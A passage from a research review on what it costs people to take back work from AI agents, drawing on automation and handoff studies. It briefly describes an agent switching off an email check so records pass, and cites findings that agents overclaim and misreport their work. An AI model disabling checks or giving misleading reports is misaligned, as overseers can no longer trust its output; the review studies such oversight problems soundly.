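A person taking back the task should not lose their feel for the controls either, because a keyboard works the same way after an hour of automation. But familiarity with the records may matter. Someone who had moved 1,400 of them by hand would know what a normal one looks like and might spot an odd one at once. Similarly, in Kessel and Wickens's study, men who had first steered the cursor were better at detecting faults when they later watched it.

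Research on vigilance doesn't apply to this manager, who was in a meeting, because it covers only users who watch the agent. The formulas for resumption lag don't apply either, because the manager never had the agent's next step in mind.

The remaining findings support six predictions. To test them, experimenters would need a comparison group that moves the earlier records by hand and then reaches the same conflict. A set of 200 records, with the agent stopping after 140, would make this practical.

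### Users will act before they understand the work

Drivers who take back the wheel often seem to act before they have looked around properly. By analogy, the manager will choose an address before finding out how the agent settled the earlier conflicts.

Parnin and Rugaber's findings suggest the opposite, because the programmers they studied rarely changed any code straight away. Unlike a driver approaching a bend, neither the programmers nor the manager had to act immediately. The prediction is therefore weak when users have to work out the next step themselves. It is stronger when the agent's message ends in a question with two buttons, because the user can then act without opening any records.

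Hapuarachchi and Edwards's proposed test of a correct return would work here. The person must state the original goal, explain what changed and give an appropriate next instruction. When the user first tries to act, an experimenter could freeze the screen and ask about the goal and the changes. If most users answered correctly, the prediction would be wrong.

### Early errors will come from building on unchecked work

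In Casner's simulator, pilots noticed that something was wrong with an instrument, but many kept following it. The manager may not even notice a problem, because a record with the wrong email looks just like one with the right email. If the manager opens a few finished records, works out the agent's rule and tells the agent to keep applying it, about 30 more addresses would be doubtful, assuming the last 600 records have the same share of conflicts.

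People have good reason to check agents' reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in about two-thirds of runs, and most of their reports on those runs were misleading. But users may not know where to look. The 73 users Mittal and colleagues surveyed thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice.

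To test the prediction, an experimenter could give some people 1,400 correct records and others the same records with planted mistakes, then trace each early error to its source. The prediction fails if people make as many errors after taking over the correct records, or if most of their errors are their own slips, such as mistyped addresses.

### Returns after a failure will cost the most

An agent that switches off an email check to get records through makes the task seem to be going better than it is, as the autopilot did on China Airlines 006. If the agent later crashes, the manager has to deal with both the crash and any bad records the missing check let through. A lost internet connection after record 1,400 would be much easier to deal with, because the records already processed could still be sound.

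The closest evidence from agents is about one agent taking over from another. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) found that coding agents given only the files needed the most steps when the previous agent had failed a test and started a repair.

Failures slow everyone down, so a slow recovery is not enough to confirm the prediction that a handback adds more time after a failure than after a planned stop. Suppose that after a planned stop, people taking over from an agent need 12 minutes to reach a correct next step, and people who have been working by hand need 5. The handback adds 7 minutes. If the times after a failure are 40 and 25 minutes, the handback adds 15, as predicted. If they are 32 and 25, it still adds 7 and the prediction is wrong, even though both groups took 20 minutes longer than after the planned stop.

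### Many small returns can cost as much as a few large ones

If the agent asked about every conflict, it would interrupt the manager about 100 times over the 2,000 records. At two minutes for each change of task, the switching would take more than three hours. Returning the task once, at the end, would avoid most of the switching, but the manager would then have to catch up on the whole job.

This prediction rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Scallen's pilots tracked no worse with the shortest cycles of automation, and nobody knows how quickly catching up gets harder as time away increases.

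Frequent returns may also make the person's answers worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By the eightieth question about email addresses, the manager may click the same button without reading.

An agent can sometimes avoid choosing between interrupting and guessing. It can set the conflicting records aside, move the rest and then present all 100 conflicts together, whereas a car can't postpone a bend. Deferring the conflicts works here because customer records are mostly independent of each other. It wouldn't work if the first answer determined how the agent had to do the rest of the task.

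A fair test would vary how often the agent returned the task while keeping the amount of automated work and the number of decisions the same. The prediction would be wrong if the total cost kept falling as returns became more frequent, all the way to one return per conflict.

### Abler agents will return work less often but leave users further behind

Bainbridge expected people to get less practice as automation required their help less often. A more capable agent might resolve 99 of the 100 conflicts and stop only at the last one. The manager would then face the hardest question without having taken part in the other decisions.

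Anthropic's reported data on its own staff fit the first half of the prediction. Human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Evidence for the second half is less direct. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent, which fits Parasuraman's gauge experiment. But researchers still dispute whether more automation makes it harder for trained crews to take a task back.

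People may also adapt. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent acts. People can still learn despite that difference. Anthropic reports that experienced users more often let Claude Code work without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often, which suggests that at least some of them were still watching.

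Experimenters could test the second half of the prediction by giving two groups the same 1,400 finished records and the same report, after only one group had answered the agent's questions during the work. If both groups then handled the next conflict equally well, being left out of the earlier decisions would have done no harm, and that half of the prediction would fail. Comparing a strong agent with a weak one would be a poor test, because the stronger agent may also leave better work and write a clearer report.

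Even if the prediction is right, more capable agents may still save their users time. Sorting out one returned task in 30 minutes takes less time than sorting out ten at 5 minutes each. But that one return can be a serious problem if it comes just before invoices go out, and the average time lost may not show this.

### A stated reason and status will shorten recovery

An agent that reports "Stopped at record 1,401 because the two emails differ" has given its reason for stopping. A status report would also include that the agent has confirmed 1,400 customers in the new system, settled 70 earlier conflicts by date, written only a name in record 1,401, and tried and failed to add a second email field. The results for I-PASS and programmers' activity records suggest that passing on such details helps.

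A status report can't remind the manager of the work, because the manager wasn't there when the agent did it. The report will have to include things that a programmer returning to their own work might remember without help.

Weaver and DeLucia found that extra information during a takeover did not help drivers. The drivers had only seconds to use it, so the finding is weak evidence about a manager who has time to reread a paragraph. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that summaries shown on return helped people correct an agent's errors in a spreadsheet.

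*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) offers a useful design for a stricter test, although it is for agents taking over from other agents. The successor is given no warning of an earlier error, told only that there is one, or told its location and type. In a version with people, the agent could stop without explanation, give a reason for stopping, or give both a reason and the task's status. If people took just as long to give a correct next instruction in all three conditions, the prediction would be wrong.

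The timing should run to the first correct instruction, because a confident but false status report could lead people to give a wrong instruction sooner. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds, and cites advice to tie status reports to records of commands, lists of changes and checks of the system itself. For the manager, the most useful line might be a count of matching customer numbers that the software produced by comparing the two systems.

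### Whether the comparison holds at all

Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on supervising automation studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, while ordinary people give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language. A critic could go further and say that the older research has no bearing on agents. The out-of-the-loop problem affects people who lose track of a task, but the manager of an agent was never tracking it. With no deadline and nothing to steer, the manager only has to check someone else's work, as editors and accountants do. And if the manager can give the task straight back, there may be no takeover to study. Earlier comparisons of autonomous vehicles and agents do little to answer this objection because, according to *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026), they have dealt mainly with levels of autonomy.

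The point about training is the weakest part of this case. Driving experiments usually test ordinary drivers, and most participants in the experiments on degree of automation were students. Wang and colleagues themselves apply Bainbridge's argument to ordinary users. The incidents they discuss include a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

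A more serious difference is that agents' work is open-ended. A car does much the same job every day, so drivers can learn where its automation fails. An agent may settle conflicts by one rule this week and another the next, so practice may help its users less. This makes the size of any effect harder to predict, but it is no reason to expect taking over from an agent to be easy.

The manager can also face a transition cost without having lost anything. Someone who had done the work by hand would know how they had settled the first 70 conflicts, and the manager doesn't. Giving the task back saves the manager from copying records, but they still have to choose an address, and choosing well depends on knowing how the earlier conflicts were settled. Endsley and Kiris found the same kind of cost outside vehicles, in navigation problems where people had nothing to steer.

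The critic is right about users who could never have done the task themselves. They have no manual performance to compare against, so it makes little sense to ask how much the handback slowed them down. It is better to measure whether their next instruction is right and how often they ask for help when they need it.

An experiment with three groups could show how much the research on automation adds. One group would take over the records from an agent. Another would get the same records, log and notes, but the experimenter would tell them that a colleague had done the work. The third would have moved the earlier records themselves. If the first two groups did equally well and both did worse than the third, the difficulty would come from taking over unfamiliar work, and research on hospital handoffs would be a better guide to it than research on cars. If people checked less and made more mistakes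 when they thought an agent had done the work, complacency about automation would be part of the problem too.

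## What has been measured when someone takes over an agent's work

No known experiment measures the office manager's transition cost by comparing people who finish an agent's job with people who do the whole job by hand. The closest evidence comes from studies of agents that take over from other agents, and of people who check, correct or interrupt an agent while it is still working on the task.

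### Coding agents that take over from one another

KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent while it worked on 75 problems from real software projects, froze the files as it had left them, and gave the job to a second agent. Each problem would take a human programmer between 15 minutes and four hours. They created 181 takeover tasks by interrupting the agent after its first change to the code, after the first test result that followed a change, and, in the 31 problems that got that far, after its first change in response to a failed test.

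Every successor received the files and the original description of the problem. Some received nothing else, while others also got the first agent's full log, a free-form summary of it, or a note with fixed fields. The first agent was always a Qwen model, and the successors were Qwen, Gemma and Devstral. The table gives the median number of steps each successor took and the share of problems it solved. A step is one entry in the agent's log, so a command and its result count as two.

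| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 steps, 46.4% | 49 steps, 42.5% | 175 steps, 34.3% |
| Files and full log | 41 steps, 52.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 73 steps, 49.2% |
| Files and summary | 53 steps, 51.4% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% |
| Files and structured note | 55 steps, 50.8% | 39 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

Any record of the earlier work cut the median number of steps, by between 20 and 59 per cent, but the saving in a typical takeover was probably smaller. KC and Budathoki also compared each run with the files-only run from the same interruption. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the saving ranged from 42–50 per cent for Qwen with the full log down to 1–18 per cent for Gemma with the structured note. In all nine comparisons the records helped, but the whole interval was below the reduction in the median.

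The gains in problems solved were less consistent. The full log raised the share solved by 6 to 15 percentage points, while summaries and structured notes made a statistically significant difference only for Devstral. These shares overstate the successors' ability, because at 61 of the 181 interruptions the first agent had already fixed the problem and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 interruptions where ordinary work remained, successors with only the files finished 14 to 24 per cent of the tasks, and the best record for each model raised that to between 24 and 28 per cent.

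The experiment did not measure the first agent carrying on without interruption, which would be the equivalent of a manual baseline. The closest comparison is Qwen working from another Qwen agent's full log, which took 41 steps. Working from the files alone took 99, so losing the log more than doubled the remaining work.

When the three models worked as first agents on the same 75 problems, their runs had medians of 107 steps for Qwen, 49 for Gemma and 167 for Devstral. If those counts cover whole runs, which KC and Budathoki don't state outright, a successor with only the files took about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

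### What the structured note contains

Software filled in half of the note's fields, and a model wrote the rest from the first agent's log and files.

| Filled in by software | Written by a model |
|---|---|
| Whether the code has changed | How the first agent understood the problem |
| Which source files changed | Work completed |
| Other files left behind | Evidence observed |
| Test outcome after the latest change | Failures and error messages |
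| Last test command | Remaining uncertainty |
| Evidence from the last test | What may need undoing |
| Whether the work still needs completing | Recommended next action |

Like I-PASS, the note covers unfinished work and possible problems as well as what has happened. Splitting the fields this way also prevents some reporting errors, because a model can't misreport the last test command if software copies it from the log.

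The structured note did not clearly beat the free-form summary. KC and Budathoki describe one problem that only the successor with the structured note solved, apparently because the note identified the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. In another, the note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor with the note failed, while those with the log or the summary succeeded. With one run for each condition, some of these differences are probably luck.

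These results support the prediction that a status report shortens recovery, at least for agents. They don't show whether a stated reason for stopping helps, because the experimenters interrupted the first agent, which had no reason of its own to stop.

KC and Budathoki's runs also offer some support for the prediction that early errors come from building on unchecked work. They told every successor to treat the records as evidence to verify, but when they inspected the runs, they found that some successors had trusted the first agent's interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach. They don't report how often this happened.

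All three successors were mid-sized open models, with 24 to 31 billion parameters, so the results don't settle which record a person should get. The opening prompt with the full log had a median length of 87,000 characters, about an hour's reading for a person, compared with 10,000 for the structured note. The log might therefore be the best record for an agent but the worst for the office manager, who would probably skim it. Steps also can't be converted into minutes of human work, because a person might recognise a familiar program, or remember why they wanted the change, and skip much of the searching that the agents did.

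### Taking over after a failed test

Given only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 steps when taking over after the first agent had failed a test and begun a repair, compared with 101 after a first change and 93 after a first test result. Gemma and Devstral also needed the most steps when a repair had begun.

This fits the prediction that taking back a task is hardest after a failure. But the first agent reached this point in only 31 of the 75 problems, and those problems may have been harder for anyone.

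For Qwen, the full log raised the share of problems solved by 1 percentage point when the takeover came after a first change, 8 after a first test result and 13 after a repair. We would expect this pattern if a successor loses more information when it takes over after a failure. However, 13 points is only 4 problems out of 31, and for Gemma the benefit was about 7 points at all three moments. These results from agents partly support the prediction, which has no support yet from studies of people.

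### Having the information and acting on it

A successor can have the right information and still do the wrong thing next. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* measures the successor's information and its next action separately, using HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, received either the most recent part of the first agent's log or a structured account of the whole job, cut to the same length.

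In 300 of the tasks, the successor had to name the lines of code that mattered for a software problem. The score for this combines precision (the share of the named lines that were relevant) and recall (the share of the relevant lines that the model named):

- score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The structured account improved every model's score. GPT-5.4, for example, rose from 0.075 to 0.229, which is still low on a scale that runs to 1. The main reason for the improvement seems to be that the structured account kept an average of 93 per cent of the relevant files the first agent had come across, while the recent log kept 13 per cent.

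The other 739 tasks were invented scenarios in which the successor had to continue the work correctly. It might have to keep a plan the user had chosen while updating the region it applied to, or avoid changing a delivery address again. The table gives the share of these tasks in which GPT-5.4 met every requirement.

| What GPT-5.4 received | All requirements met |
|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 42.8% |
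| Recent log | 44.7% |
| Structured account | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| Correct current state | 85.3% |

Even with the complete history, GPT-5.4 failed at least one requirement in 42 per cent of the tasks. Supplying the correct current state removed about two-thirds of those failures. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out that state from the history. For the office manager, a short, accurate statement of the database's current state may be more useful than a complete log. But the researchers already knew the correct state in these tasks. When another model had to work it out and write it down, as an agent would in practice, the result was the 52.1 per cent for the structured account.

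Models that were good at finding information were not always good at continuing an agent's work. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was almost the best at locating code but came fifth of six on the average score for continuing. Endsley and Kaber's box task showed a similar split between understanding and recovery.

The structured account's benefit for continuing the work is less certain than its benefit for finding code. For all six models, it increased the share of tasks in which every requirement was met. But when the researchers also required the successor to report an order's status correctly in a particular field, the structured account helped only GPT-5.4. The other five models did worse with it than with the recent log, although four of those five differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage because it had also written the candidate tasks and helped to select them.

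Agents rarely repeated finished work. In the 114 takeovers where the structured account recorded an address update as complete, only two agents repeated it.

### People who return to an agent's spreadsheet

Chang and colleagues ran the closest experiment with people. Thirty participants, mostly in their early twenties, solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers instructed the agent to enter two wrong scores in each column of 16, for up to three columns in an eight-minute session. Participants gained 3 points for each correct score and lost 12 for each wrong one. The researchers made the penalty that large because people in pilot tests had overlooked the agent's errors when the penalty was smaller.

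Participants who could follow the agent only through an ordinary chat window left an average of 2.51 errors in the spreadsheet. With a text summary in a small side window, the average hardly changed, at 2.32. With the full Sidekick system, it fell to 1.31. Sidekick added a coloured status signal, screenshots, and a narrated summary with a replay when the participant returned to the agent.

This supports the prediction that status information helps people recover, but the experiment tested all of Sidekick's features together. Twenty-one participants said the colours were useful, so the summary on return may account for only part of the benefit. The side window's colour never changed, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine".

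The result also shows that people often leave an agent's errors uncorrected even when they have good reason to look for them, which is half of the prediction about unchecked work. The other half, that people then make new errors by building on the old ones, remains untested because nobody had to use the scores for anything.

Unlike the office manager, the participants switched between tasks 12 or 13 times in each session, so they were never away from the agent for long. They were more like Parasuraman's participants, who monitored automated gauges while doing other work, than like someone returning from a meeting.

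The experiment included sessions in which people did both jobs alone. They scored about 115 points on average, compared with 148 with the agent and a chat window and 162 with Sidekick. The agent therefore helped participants more than checking it hindered them. The published results don't compare the errors people missed in the agent's columns with the errors they made in their own, so how much the transition itself hurt their performance is still unknown.

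### When people step in

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, recorded 12 professional designers working with an agent in the design program Figma. The designers could edit the canvas while the agent was working on it. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each consisting of one request and the agent's work on it, and a turn could include several kinds of behaviour:

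- The designer watched the agent in 70 per cent of turns.
- The designer left it alone to do something else in 69 per cent.
- The designer worked on the design at the same time in 34 per cent.
- The designer gave it new instructions in 27 per cent.
- The designer stopped it in 7 per cent.

Some of the simultaneous work was a kind of takeover. Designers copied the agent's unfinished design and developed the copy themselves, or completed one of its remaining subtasks while it was working on another. They often stepped in because the quality had dropped or the agent had misunderstood the request. They also did so to see a result sooner, or because the unfinished work had given them an idea.

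Designers always watched before they stepped in. Those who didn't yet know what the agent could do often watched until it finished, even when they saw something they might have changed. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that people act before they understand the work. The designers chose when to step in, which the office manager could not do, and Son and colleagues did not test what the designers understood at that point.

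An earlier version of the agent could not distinguish its own changes from the designers', and it sometimes reversed their edits. Designers who saw this happen stopped intervening. The same could happen when someone corrects a few records and gives the task back, if the agent can't distinguish that person's corrections from its own changes.

In Anthropic's usage data, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. They most often did so to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. In 7 per cent of interruptions, people had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7 per cent they wanted to do the next step themselves, so about one interruption in seven was a deliberate takeover. We don't know how well those takeovers went.

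When Claude Code stopped by itself, 35 per cent of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 12 per cent to ask for a password or other access, and 11 per cent to get approval. These should need very different amounts of catching up. A user can paste in a password without knowing anything about the work, but has to understand the work to choose well between two approaches. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, so few users had been away for long.

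Studies of usage data differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, and found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5 per cent. Differences in the users, the dates and how each team's software recognised a question could all contribute to the discrepancy.

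The fall in interventions by Anthropic's staff supports the prediction that more capable agents will return work less often. But if people give more capable agents harder tasks, and harder tasks lead to more questions, the number of returns may not fall. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to give weaker and stronger agents the same tasks.

Baumann and colleagues also found that users objected to the agent's work after about 46 per cent of prompts, so they were not passively accepting whatever it produced. Still, when the agent wrote nearly all the code in a commit (a saved set of changes), the commit added 0.47 security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The two kinds of commit may have come from different kinds of project, so the gap does not measure how much users missed.

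Users can also fail to take back a task because they don't notice that the agent needs input. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes developers who ran several coding agents at once and sometimes discovered that one had been waiting for an answer. Of the 16 developers surveyed for the paper, 11 had missed changes in an agent's status and 15 had difficulty reconstructing its decisions. Watching the agent closely may not prevent that difficulty. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), 10 of 12 participants often watched their agent to catch mistakes, but participants still found it difficult to keep up with everything it had done.

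### What people understand after AI has helped

The second part of the prediction about more capable agents was that users who took little part in the work would be further behind when they had to take it back. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, provide the best evidence on this, although they studied a chat assistant rather than an agent. They gave 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use an assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

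The programmers with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz and were not significantly faster at the tasks. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, the largest gap was in debugging, which is the skill someone most needs when they take over broken code. Shen and Tamkin think the other programmers learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from screen recordings. Average quiz scores were between 65 and 86 per cent in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and between 24 and 39 per cent in the three where they relied on the assistant to write or debug the code. People who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result had the highest average.

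If that last finding holds up, a person could let an agent do the work and still be ready to take over, provided they study what it did afterwards. The evidence is weak, because only 26 people had the assistant and they chose how to use it. Those who asked good questions may have been better at learning new libraries anyway.

The trial indirectly supports the prediction and fits the result of Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment. But Shen and Tamkin's programmers took a quiz instead of taking over unfinished code. They were also learning something new, so we can't infer how an expert would do after leaving familiar work to an agent for an afternoon.

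Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When sessions ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, 4 per cent of those with novices ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15 per cent of those with experts. Novices abandoned 19 per cent of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7 per cent. "Novice" here means new to the subject of the task, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to follow could count as an expert without being a programmer.

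That fits Bainbridge's point that the person who gets the difficult cases needs more skill than usual. It would also be good news for the office manager, who may know a lot about the company's customers and nothing about code. However, Claude rated each user's expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so the rating may reflect how the session went. Some people who abandoned a session may also have finished the work by hand, and those are the people we most want to know about.

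### Experiments that come close

Hapuarachchi and Edwards plan to have people return to several small projects that agents have worked on, after a short break and again the next day. Some agents will have asked a question, some made an incomplete fix, and some changed something unexpected. The study compares three ways of arranging the agents' work on screen. It should show which arrangement helps, and whether people can state the goal and the changes when they act. Because people return to an agent's work in all three arrangements, it won't show how much easier the work would have been for someone who had done it all along.

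Other studies did not measure a takeover. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed a completed job and then started a related one with the agent. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), they looked for an agent's errors at checkpoints. Mittal and colleagues asked people how they would recover from failures described in short scenarios, so the answers show what people intend to do. For voice agents, according to *Souffleur* (2026), there are no known measurements of how people resume a conversation.

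Fourteen of the 16 developers in the *ParallelPilot* survey found switching between agents mentally taxing. But nobody has varied how often people return to a task while keeping the work the same, so we don't know whether many small returns burden people as much as a few large ones.

Much of what a first experiment would need already exists. Researchers could give programmers the half-finished tasks from KC and Budathoki's study, with only the files, a structured note or the full log, and have another group start the same problems from scratch. Including the problems the first agent had already solved would also be useful, because a person who doesn't trust the agent's work might spend an hour redoing what was already right.
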